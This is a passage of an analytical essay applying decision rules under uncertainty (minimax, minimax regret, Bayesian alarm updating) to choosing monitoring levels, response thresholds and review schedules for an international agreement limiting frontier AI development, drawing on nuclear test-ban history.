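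Minimax comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who in 1950 called it reasonable when a prior distribution "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". The worst cases are 65, 50 and 38 units, so a government using minimax buys heavy monitoring, which has the smallest. Compared with medium, heavy saves 12 units if the rival is fast and wastes 24 or 26 if it isn't. A planner using minimax ignores that waste, because every option's worst case is in the 4-month column.

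Leonard Savage, another statistician, proposed minimax regret in 1951. The regret of an option is the difference between its cost and that of the best option for the same breakout time:

| Monitoring | Regret, 4 months | Regret, 12 months | Regret, 30 months | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 27 | 6 | 0 | 27 |
| Medium | 12 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Heavy | 0 | 24 | 28 | 28 |

The government now buys medium monitoring. Heavy monitoring has gone from the best option to the worst, because spending 30 units on a slow rival when 2 would have been enough now counts as a mistake.

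*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) compared minimax with minimax regret on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under minimax and 0.329 under minimax regret. This advantage for minimax regret is modest and comes from very simple problems.

Maxmin expected utility is for planners who know something about the probabilities but can't settle on one distribution. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) explains it with two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the mix in the other is unknown. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability explains this, since the chances of red and of black in the unknown urn would both have to be below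 half. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people keep a range of probabilities in mind and judge each bet by the least favourable one. They prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if they did this. One condition is that a person who likes two bets equally never likes a mixture of them less. Someone who tosses a coin to decide which colour to back in the unknown urn, for example, has a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the mix.

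Suppose the analysts agree only that the chance of a 4-month breakout lies between 10 and 40 percent, and divide the remaining probability three to one between 12 and 30 months. Every option does worst at 40 percent, where the average costs are about 32, 23 and 33 units. The government therefore buys medium protection, and would switch to heavy only if the analysts couldn't rule out a chance above about two-thirds. The width of the range reflects how far the government trusts its analysts. The rule becomes minimising expected cost if they narrow the range to a single distribution, and minimax if they can't rule out any distribution, as Anderson and Zachary point out.

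A cap on miss probability, which operations researchers call a chance constraint, lets officials choose a level of monitoring without estimating the cost of a late response. With the 20–60–20 weights, the average miss probabilities are 18 percent for light monitoring, 10.5 percent for medium and 1.6 percent for heavy. A strict 10 percent cap excludes medium by half a percentage point and leaves only heavy, which costs more than seven times as much. A sensible planner would ask the designers whether medium monitoring could produce findings every 2.5 months instead of 2.6, which would almost exactly meet the cap. If it can't, spending 26 extra units on heavy monitoring to cut the miss probability by 9 points makes sense only if a late response costs at least 290 units, nearly three times what the officials said.

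### The chance that the rival tries

The calculations so far assume that the rival attempts a breakout, but the planner has to weight the harm from a late response by the probability of an attempt. With the 20–60–20 weights, the average harm from late responses is 18.6 units per attempt under light monitoring, 10.4 under medium and 1.6 under heavy. If the chance of an attempt over the life of the agreement is 10 percent, the expected total for light monitoring, including the monitoring itself, is 2 + 0.1 × 18.6, or about 3.9 units, compared with 5.0 for medium and 30.2 for heavy.

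The government now buys light monitoring. Medium monitoring would still cut the loss from an attempt by about 8 units, but with a 10 percent chance of an attempt, that saves only about 0.8 units on average, less than the 2 extra units it costs. Medium monitoring becomes worthwhile when the chance of an attempt is above about one in four.

Neither minimax rule takes account of how likely the rival is to attempt a breakout. Adding a fourth column for a rival that never tries, with costs of 2, 4 and 30, would not change either rule's choice. Under minimax, the government would buy heavy monitoring even if the chance of an attempt were one in a million.

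The calculation treats the probability of an attempt as fixed, but monitoring also deters attempts. Suppose the rival has a 20 percent chance of attempting a breakout under light monitoring. If medium monitoring left that chance unchanged, its total cost would be 6.1 units, compared with 5.7 for light monitoring. If it halved the chance, its total cost would fall to 5.0 units and the government should buy it. But monitoring deters slow rivals more easily than fast ones. If medium monitoring deterred every rival except those with a 4-month breakout time, its total cost would be 5.8 units, slightly more than that of light monitoring.

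When the attempt probability under light monitoring is only 10 percent, deterrence can't justify an upgrade, because light monitoring costs 3.9 units including the risk, while medium monitoring costs 4 before counting any risk.

### Depending on the list

A planner who uses minimax avoids having to choose probabilities, but the choice of cases becomes critical. In the example, the decision depends on how fast a breakout the analysts include:

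| Fastest breakout on the list | Worst-case costs: light, medium, heavy | Choice under minimax |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 41, 25, 31 | Medium |
| 4 months | 65, 50, 38 | Heavy |
| 2 months | 102, 104, 130 | Light |

A two-month breakout leaves no time for a two-month response, so all three options fail in the worst case, and light monitoring is the cheapest of them. An analyst who urged caution by adding a more frightening case would therefore move the government from the most monitoring to the least. Anderson and Zachary warn about this kind of scenario, in which every option does badly and a tiny difference between them determines the decision.

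Anderson and Zachary also prove that, under fairly general conditions, when a planner uses minimax to set one continuous quantity, such as the average detection time, at most two scenarios determine the result. If analysts listed fifty scenarios, at least 48 would make no difference. They conclude that minimax often replaces an arbitrary set of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

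The planner must also decide which uncertainties to describe with probabilities. The table uses ordinary probabilities for detection but treats breakout time as unknown. A planner who distrusted the detection probabilities too would have to allow for a late response in every column. The worst cases would again be 102, 104 and 130 units, so the government would buy light monitoring.

Minimax regret is steadier, and the government buys medium monitoring under all three lists. But regret depends on which options are available, including ones the government would never choose. Suppose the rival offers trade concessions worth 30 units if the government gives up inspections altogether. Without inspections, the response would be late for every 4-month breakout, half of the 12-month ones and 5 percent of the 30-month ones. Accepting the offer would therefore have total costs of 70, 20 and −25 units.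 Its largest regret is 32, so the government refuses. But accepting would have been the best option against a slow rival, so the offer raises medium's largest regret to 29, while light's stays at 27, and the government buys light monitoring instead. A rival that wanted fewer inspections could make the offer knowing that the government would refuse it.

Anderson and Zachary prove that this weakness is general. If an option is the single cheapest in at least one scenario, adding a suitable option that nobody will pick can make it the minimax regret choice. They also show that a planner who bases decisions on regret can prevent this only by effectively minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A government negotiating with a clever rival should therefore be wary of applying minimax regret mechanically.

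### How deep the ignorance goes

Defenders of worst-case rules reply that minimizing expected cost only looks better because someone made up the probabilities. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but can't assign them probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, argues that such uncertainty is real and asks how anyone could say whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

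Many economists respond that people reveal probabilities through their choices. Sunstein answers that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean that the dogs know the odds. When pressed, as in the imaginary bets described earlier, a person can always produce a number, but it may be too poorly founded to act on.

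A related dispute is whether minimax is absurdly timid. Anderson and Zachary call it an extreme form of risk aversion, because a planner who minimises expected cost would make the same choice if their dislike of bad outcomes grew without limit. Sunstein, discussing maximin, the equivalent rule for benefits, thinks this charge begs the question because it assumes the planner has probabilities and ignores them, whereas the rule is meant for people who have none. Sunstein is right about people without probabilities, but the charge does apply to a government that has a breakout distribution but still plans for the fastest case.

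Manski defends rules that don't need probabilities by arguing that experts often claim to know more than they do, which he calls "incredible certitude". Climate scientists, for instance, usually combine the results of several dozen modelling groups into one projection, though they have no agreed way to identify the best model. Manski and two colleagues instead treated each credible model as possibly correct and used minimax regret to choose a policy. A planner with conflicting models of a rival could do the same. Manski accepts that a government choosing this way can call its choice reasonable but not optimal, and that the method covers only the possibilities somebody has thought of.

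Minimax and minimax regret let a planner choose without probabilities. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, wrote that these rules are usually prescribed for "complete ignorance", which he considered rare or non-existent. Most hard problems fall between complete ignorance and known odds. He called them ambiguous, and his examples include the results of research and development and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent, both of which are part of a breakout estimate.

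Ellsberg also asked people to choose between hypothetical bets that had the same best and worst outcomes but differed in how much was known about the odds. Anyone using minimax would have been indifferent, yet most people had firm preferences, and many kept them after he pointed out that no set of probabilities could justify them. Ellsberg concluded that under ambiguity many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, which is much milder than planning only for the worst. In the example, if the rival attempts a breakout, medium is still the best choice even after the chance of a 4-month breakout is doubled from 20 to 40 percent.

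Sunstein agrees that pure uncertainty is rare and that officials can usually put some bounds on a probability. He recommends checking whether the decision is the same throughout that range, which he calls breakeven analysis. In the example, light monitoring would be cheapest as long as the chance of an attempt was below about 12 percent, even if every attempt were the 4-month kind. A government confident of that bound could choose without a breakout distribution, but one that could only place the chance between 5 and 30 percent would need the distribution.

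In that second situation, it helps to look at what the extra protection costs. Sunstein builds on three conditions under which the philosopher John Rawls thought maximin plausible:

- nobody can give reliable probabilities;
- the chooser cares little about what the cautious option gives up;
- the other options have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

Moving from light to medium monitoring fits these conditions fairly well because it gives up only 2 units, while moving from medium to heavy gives up 26 and doesn't fit them. A government that distrusts its estimate of the attempt probability therefore has a good case for choosing medium monitoring as insurance, but not for choosing heavy.

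The cost of caution matters even more when there are several dangers. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, alongside other serious hazards with known chances of up to 90 percent. If it spends whatever it takes to remove even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for a hazard that is very likely to strike. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), he concludes that the maximin rule would generally do more harm than good in regulation. One exception is when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then support removing them anyway.

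### Whether extinction settles the matter

Some people will object that 100 units is far too little for a late response. They will argue that if breakout could end in human extinction, a government should get as much protection as it can.

The right level of monitoring depends on the size of the loss. With a 10 percent chance of an attempt and the 20–60–20 weights, the government should switch from light to medium monitoring if a late response costs more than about 250 units, and to heavy if it costs more than about 2,900. The second threshold is about 1,450 times the cost of light monitoring, and most people would put the loss from human extinction well above that. Minimizing expected cost then leads to heavy monitoring, without using minimax. So the risk of extinction justifies heavy monitoring if a late response is the only way to reach a catastrophe.

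Moving from medium to heavy monitoring cuts the chance of an unstopped breakout from about 1.1 percent to 0.2 percent. But the rival may find heavy monitoring too intrusive and refuse to sign. If the open race that follows has a 10 percent chance of ending in the same catastrophe, the gain disappears once demanding heavy monitoring raises the chance of refusal by about nine percentage points.

A state could plausibly refuse on these grounds. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the records that show whether a training run stayed within its limit could also reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which facilities do national security work. The article adds that better AI analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but also helps them infer such secrets.

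False alarms could cancel the gain too. Suppose medium monitoring produces six false alarms in ten years, and heavy monitoring produces about 20 because it generates findings about three times as often. If each false alarm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a catastrophic war, moving from medium to heavy monitoring adds about 1.4 percentage points of risk, more than the 0.9 points it removes.

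All these figures are invented, and the true ones could favour heavy monitoring. But they show that once every option carries some chance of catastrophe, making the catastrophe larger no longer favours any of them. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the government should choose the option with the lowest total chance of one. Minimax can't help it choose, because every option has the same worst case. Sunstein made a similar criticism of the precautionary principle in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, arguing that it forbids every course of action, including inaction.

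The chances of refusal and of accidental war are at least as hard to estimate as breakout time, but a planner who leaves them out has in effect set them to zero. The argument from extinction is strongest for measures that add little risk elsewhere, such as protecting the leading AI system from theft. Sunstein ends by supporting strong protection against genuine catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He adds that taking too many precautions matters little, which is hard to accept when the precautions could cause a war.

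### Who decides

Manski divides the work between society, which decides how good or bad each outcome would be, and researchers, who determine which outcomes are possible. For an AI agreement, analysts would supply the breakout distribution and inspectors the detection rates, while political leaders would decide how bad a late response would be and how much risk to tolerate. Analysts can still change the decision by choosing which cases to list, so political leaders should see the list as well as the result.

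The United States and the Soviet Union argued over this kind of tolerance in their talks on a nuclear test ban. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviets feared espionage. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union proposed three inspections in August 1960, when the Americans were suggesting 20, and withdrew its offer of any inspections in November 1961. By February 1963, the Americans had come down to seven a year, and the Soviets said they might agree to two or three.

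War on the Rocks describes both three and seven as political judgements about how much residual uncertainty each government should accept, not as technical findings. In an invented example, seismologists fail to identify 70 events in a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose among them at random. Three inspections would give a 4 percent chance of visiting the test site, and seven would give 10 percent. If ten of the events were tests, the chances of visiting at least one site would be 37 and 68 percent. Seismologists could calculate these chances, but they couldn't determine how high a chance was enough. Even within the Kennedy administration, officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

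Both sides might have met their real needs without agreeing on a number. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* records April 1963 newspaper reports of a Western proposal to spread a lump sum of inspections, believed to be 30, over seven years. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, suggested that the Americans could accept the Soviet figure of three inspections for the whole country and ask for two more in the Kurile Islands alone. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kuriles and Kamchatka, remote areas with little military importance. He judged that this arrangement would deter secret testing about as well as a single quota of five.

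Wiesner also proposed pooling the quotas over five years, with 15 inspections for the whole country and 10 for the Kuriles. No more than four of the 15 and three of the 10 could take place in any one year. The Soviets would keep their average of three inspections a year for the country as a whole, and the Americans could carry out seven in a year when they were most suspicious.

On 15 July 1963, Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would permit no inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind whose ban would have required inspectors.

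In an AI negotiation, political leaders could at least argue about the risk instead of the number of inspections. In the example, with a 10 percent chance of an attempt, light monitoring leaves a 1.8 percent chance of an unstopped breakout for 2 units, medium leaves 1.1 percent for 4, and heavy leaves 0.2 percent for 30. Analysts can defend those figures, but ministers have to decide which risk to accept and take responsibility for that decision if a breakout happens.

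## Revising the estimate and the margins over time

A government that chooses its monitoring when it signs an agreement bases that choice on the breakout time at that date. But breakout time changes while the agreement is in force, even if everyone complies, because factories keep making chips.

In Gan's model, a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader if it starts cheating on the first day. If it starts after a year of full compliance, it needs only 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74 months. The capability gap is unchanged because neither country has done any forbidden research. But computing power has doubled every six months, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips to close the same gap.

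The extra chips speed up the follower's own research but not the diffusion of the leader's ideas, which helps explain why catch-up time only about halves over two years in which computing power grows sixteenfold. Catch-up time falls faster for a rival that doesn't depend on the leader's ideas. If such a rival has as much computing power as the leader and is six months behind, its catch-up time falls from 4.4 months to 2.4 after one year and 1.2 after two.

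A detection deadline that is short enough when a treaty starts can therefore become too long to be useful, even if everyone complies. Gan gives the example of inspectors who must find any violation within a year. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and the inspectors find out ten months later, they have met their deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

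It is less clear how far this applies to a hidden programme, which may be unable to add chips under inspection, but better algorithms could have a similar effect. Scher and colleagues point out that if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch will fall at the same rate. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to about 5 after one year and below 2 after two. They want to restrict AI research partly to prevent this, so how fast the window shrinks depends on how well those restrictions work.

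### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

Gan also asks how long both countries would go on paying for enough monitoring to deter cheating. He uses the payoffs described earlier, in which compliance is worth 2.5 units, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1.0. With a detection window of $w$ months, deterrence requires at least

$$m = \frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{3.2-1.0}{2.5-1.0} \approx \frac{0.383}{w}$$

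findings a month on average. A shorter window requires more findings, and findings cost money. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 units for every finding a month it can produce. The agreement is worth only 1.5 units more than a race, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about one finding every 18 months. That rate deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.9 months long. The follower's catch-up time drops below this in month 18.9, and from then on deterrence costs more than the agreement is worth.

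The date moves a lot with the cost of monitoring and the time a response takes:

| Monitoring cost | Immediate response | One-month response | Two-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gan's figure | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Gan's figure | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |

In Gan's calculation, each month of response time shortens the agreement by about four months. The calculation stops at month 31.8 because the pause lasts 36 months, and a breakout that began later would finish only after the leader had restarted on schedule.

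These dates rest on many assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, assumes that every finding is true, and treats a temporary lead as valuable in itself. He also fixes the window for catching a cheating leader at 12 months. If that window shrinks as well, the agreement can last only until month 12.4. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, it lasts until month 10.9. If diffusion supplies 61 percent of the follower's progress instead of 81, it lasts until month 8. A verified commitment by both sides to do the same safety research makes the agreement more valuable and extends it to month 25.5. Gan calls the results conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last, so negotiators shouldn't write month 18.9 into a treaty. The more useful result is that the agreement weakens with time and that cheaper monitoring and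 faster responses prolong it.

His standard also requires only deterrence, and a rival that cheats anyway still has a 68 percent chance of success. With the monitoring these countries are willing to pay for, cutting that chance to 10 percent would take a window of about 41 months, which is longer than they ever have.

### A schedule for the running example

The analysts in the running example can apply the same proportional fall to their own distribution, keeping the log standard deviation at 0.7. Because Gan's path is for a different endpoint, the result illustrates the method and is not a forecast. The response still takes two months, and the government still tolerates a 10 percent chance of a miss.

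| Months since signature | Median breakout time | Chance of breakout within two months | Miss probability if findings still come every 2.5 months | Average detection time needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.5% | 10% | 2.5 months |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.0% | 13% | 1.9 months |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.9% | 18% | 1.4 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 3.5% | 24% | 0.8 months |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.6% | 33% | 0.3 months |

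If the monitoring system stays the same, the miss probability more than triples in two years. Keeping it at 10 percent requires nearly twice as many findings after one year and more than seven times as many after two. Around month 28, the 10th percentile of breakout time falls below the two-month response time, and no amount of detection can keep the miss probability at 10 percent.

A faster response helps most towards the end. If the government can cut its response time to one month by month 24, findings have to arrive only every 1.2 months instead of every ten days. A planner who sees this table when the treaty is signed would probably spend the first year making the response faster.

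Each target should be strict enough for the last day before the next review, when protection is weakest. With annual reviews, the planner needs to start with an average detection time of 1.4 months. The miss probability is then about 5 percent at first and rises to 10 percent by the first review. With reviews every six months, an average of 1.9 months is enough at first, but the parties have to negotiate twice as often.

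Writing the whole schedule into the original text is safer than relying on later amendments, which need the consent of the state they would expose. With the schedule in the text, the targets tighten unless both sides agree to relax them. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the technical body can tighten limits on training, cluster size and research immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. The draft also caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, and only a consensus of the council can raise the cap.

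### What alarms and silence say about cheating

Reviews also have to account for what monitoring has found. Suppose analysts estimate a 5 percent chance that a violation is under way. Suppose also that an inspection has an 80 percent chance of raising an alarm if there is a violation, and a 5 percent chance if there isn't.

We can picture a thousand rivals in this position. Fifty are cheating, and the inspection catches 40 of them. The other 950 are complying, but about 48 set off a false alarm. An alarm therefore comes from a cheat in 40 cases out of 88:

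$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 46\%.$$

If there is no alarm, the rival is either one of the 10 cheats the inspection missed or one of the roughly 900 states that complied, so the probability that it is cheating falls to about 1 percent.

Officials will probably find 46 percent surprisingly low for an inspection that sounds accurate. It is low because compliant rivals are so much more common in this example that false alarms outnumber true ones, even though each compliant rival rarely triggers one. The figure also depends heavily on the false alarm rate. An alarm means a 68 percent chance of a violation if that rate is 2 percent, but only a 30 percent chance if it is 10 percent. Inspectors can measure the false alarm rate at sites known to be clean, which is easier than measuring how often they catch real violations.

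A second alarm would raise the probability from 46 to 93 percent if it came from an unrelated source with the same error rates, but it would add nothing if it came from the same faulty sensor. Likewise, a second clean inspection should lower the estimate from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent if the two inspections could fail independently. But if inspectors would miss a violation only because they didn't know about the building where it took place, the estimate should stay at 1 percent.

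Evidence that a rival is complying also weakens with time. If the rival has a 5 percent chance of starting a violation in any year, the probability that it is in violation is back above 3 percent six months after a clean inspection. The 5 percent may also need to rise, because a rival is more likely to try when success looks easier. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* models this for nuclear weapons by letting more states attempt a secret bomb when detection technology falls behind the technology that helps them build one. In its middle scenario, this raises the chance of an undetected bomb programme within ten years from about 23 to 30 percent. The model's detection figures are shaky, but the same reasoning applies to an agreement whose window is shrinking. If the starting probability has risen to 10 percent by the second year, the same alarm means a 64 percent chance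 of a violation.

An alarm should also change the breakout estimate. The chance that a programme finishes before a two-month response takes effect is 0.5 percent if inspectors find it on its first day, but about 14 percent if it has already been running for six months. Investigators should therefore try early on to establish when the violation began.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A government that waits for certainty will often be too late, while one that acts on every alarm will often punish a compliant rival. Graduated responses let it do something useful at each level of evidence. A measure is worth taking once the probability of a violation exceeds

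$$p^* = \frac{\text{harm if the rival is innocent}}{\text{harm if the rival is innocent} + \text{benefit if it is guilty}}.$$

Some invented values show how the thresholds spread out:

| Measure | Harm if innocent | Benefit if guilty | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand an inspection | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Suspend chip sales | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Strike a data centre | 9 | 1 | 90% |

A single alarm, at 46 percent, justifies an inspection and a suspension of chip sales. A strike would need the second, independent alarm.

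The MIRI draft follows a similar order, from diplomacy and sanctions to measures that disrupt the work. It also requires a state to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council calling an inspection. But the council can call one only by consensus, so an accused member could block it by refusing. Refusal is some evidence of cheating, but compliant states have secrets too. If a cheat would refuse 80 percent of the time and a compliant state 40 percent, a refusal raises the probability of cheating from 46 to 63 percent, well short of the threshold for a strike.

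This system works only if there is time to collect the second piece of evidence. In the running example, spending a month on checking before a two-month response raises the chance of acting too late against a new programme from 0.5 to 2.4 percent when the treaty is signed, and from 7 to 18 percent by month 24. A government whose planning value is two months will think it has no time to check, even when the distribution shows that it has plenty. It will act on the first alarm, and in more than half of such cases the rival will have done nothing wrong.

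The rival can anticipate this, and if each side expects the other to strike on weak evidence, each has a reason to strike first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American–Chinese race as a series of strategic interactions. It begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which both sides sabotage each other, although mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth. A single round leaves out the repeated dealings that an agreement depends on, so this first result may overstate the danger between treaty partners.

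One way to reduce the pressure is to make a late response less disastrous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue for making the American AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Resilience reduces the harm from responding a month late, so the government can plan on a longer breakout time and check its alarms. This helps if breakout means that the rival gets ahead, but much less if it means a system able to destroy humanity.

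### Reviews that depend on what states believe

Gan's window shrinks as computing power grows, which can be tracked by date. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Sytsma and Moon, describes a loss of protection that depends on beliefs. It models two states racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in every period until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

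In the model, verification deters cheating less as the states come to believe that AGI is near, because less time remains to punish a cheat. Suppose a rival gains 10 units by cheating, inspectors discover it after 10 months, and sanctions then take away one unit a month until AGI arrives. If AGI is 40 months away, the rival loses 30 units to sanctions and is worse off for cheating. If AGI is 15 months away, it loses only 5 and comes out ahead, even though inspectors detect the cheating just as quickly.

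Fear of a shared catastrophe still deters some cheating, but only the prospect of detection deters a state that mainly wants to reach AGI first. RAND concludes that when AGI seems imminent, only measures tied to what happens after AGI may still work. One such measure would be an agreement to share AGI's benefits only with states that had complied. RAND advises states to develop these measures early, while ordinary punishment can still back them up.

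An agreement therefore needs reviews triggered by new evidence as well as scheduled ones. For example, the parties could meet within a month if an AI system passes a named test of research ability, or if an agreed panel's median forecast for AGI moves a year earlier. But a state may change its private beliefs long before any public test triggers a review. The first review should also include negotiations on what happens after AGI, because the threat behind them may be gone by the last review.

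RAND adds that a state can't prove its compliance if it can't see what its own AI industry is doing. The first review should therefore check whether each party has working chip registries, licences and audits. If a party lacks them, years with no reported violations are weak evidence that it has complied.

### Notice periods and the date of the last useful review

A state may also decide at a review to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends an agreement that ends after five years, with a possible two-year extension, and lets a party withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

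The four-month notice period comes from a kind of breakout estimate. In the paper's scenario, a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty limit and starts building a data centre. Members should be able to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. The fastest construction of a frontier facility so far took about four months, so the notice period shouldn't be longer than that. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements cited in the paper. If construction gets faster, the notice period should shrink too, so each review should reconsider it.

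A longer notice period gives the remaining parties more warning of a lawful exit, and the MIRI draft requires 12 months. But if giving notice is the only lawful way for an honest party to restart after catching a cheat, the notice period becomes part of its response time. In the running example, a four-month response can just meet the 10 percent target at signature, but can't meet it from about the eighth month. With a 12-month notice period, half of all attempts would succeed even if the government learned of them at once. An agreement with a long notice period therefore needs a separate right to suspend obligations on credible evidence of a violation. The MIRI draft's article on protective action serves a similar purpose.

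The notice period also sets the latest date for a review. In the running example, the target can no longer be met after about month 28. A government that wants to leave lawfully by then must give its four months' notice by month 24, so the review has to finish before that. In Gan's main example, where cooperation stops being worthwhile in month 18.9, the deadline for notice is about month 15, or about month 7 if the notice period is 12 months.

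The five-year term is meant to give a new organisation time to work out when the parties could safely relax the limits. Detection targets need their first review much sooner than that. The paper also warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing to resume. Those preparations may shorten breakout time just before expiry, so the parties should decide on renewal well ahead of the end date.

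### How revisions go wrong

Later estimates tend to stay too close to the figure in the signed treaty. If a treaty promised a one-year breakout time, officials have defended that number in public, and analysts will find it easier to report 11 months than 8. To guard against this, some analysts can rebuild the estimate from its parts without looking at the old total. The office should also publish at signature how it expects breakout time to fall. If the estimates are honest, later revisions should land above that path about as often as below it. Five revisions in a row that all shorten the estimate more than expected would happen by chance only about one time in 32, and would suggest that the office is abandoning its old figure in small steps.

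People also choose the end of a range that suits them. Epoch AI's interval for chips smuggled into China runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Suppose a rival could use all of these chips in secret, has no other source of progress, and would need 12 months to break out with the median number. On Gan's square-root assumption, it would need about 18 months at the low end of the interval and 8 at the high end. A minister defending the treaty could quote 18 months and an opponent 8, both from the same source. If every review has to report the same percentiles, people will notice when either of them switches to the other end.

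Officials may also mistake greater uncertainty in the estimate for a faster rival. The earlier correction for overconfidence lowered the 10th percentile from 4.9 to 3.3 months without changing the median, and an official who sees only the new 10th percentile may conclude that the rival has sped up. Faster detection is needed in either case, but only a faster rival gives the government a reason to accuse anyone or prepare a response. If the analysts have only become less sure, the government may do better to spend money on finding out more, and it should tell the rival why it is asking for more inspections.
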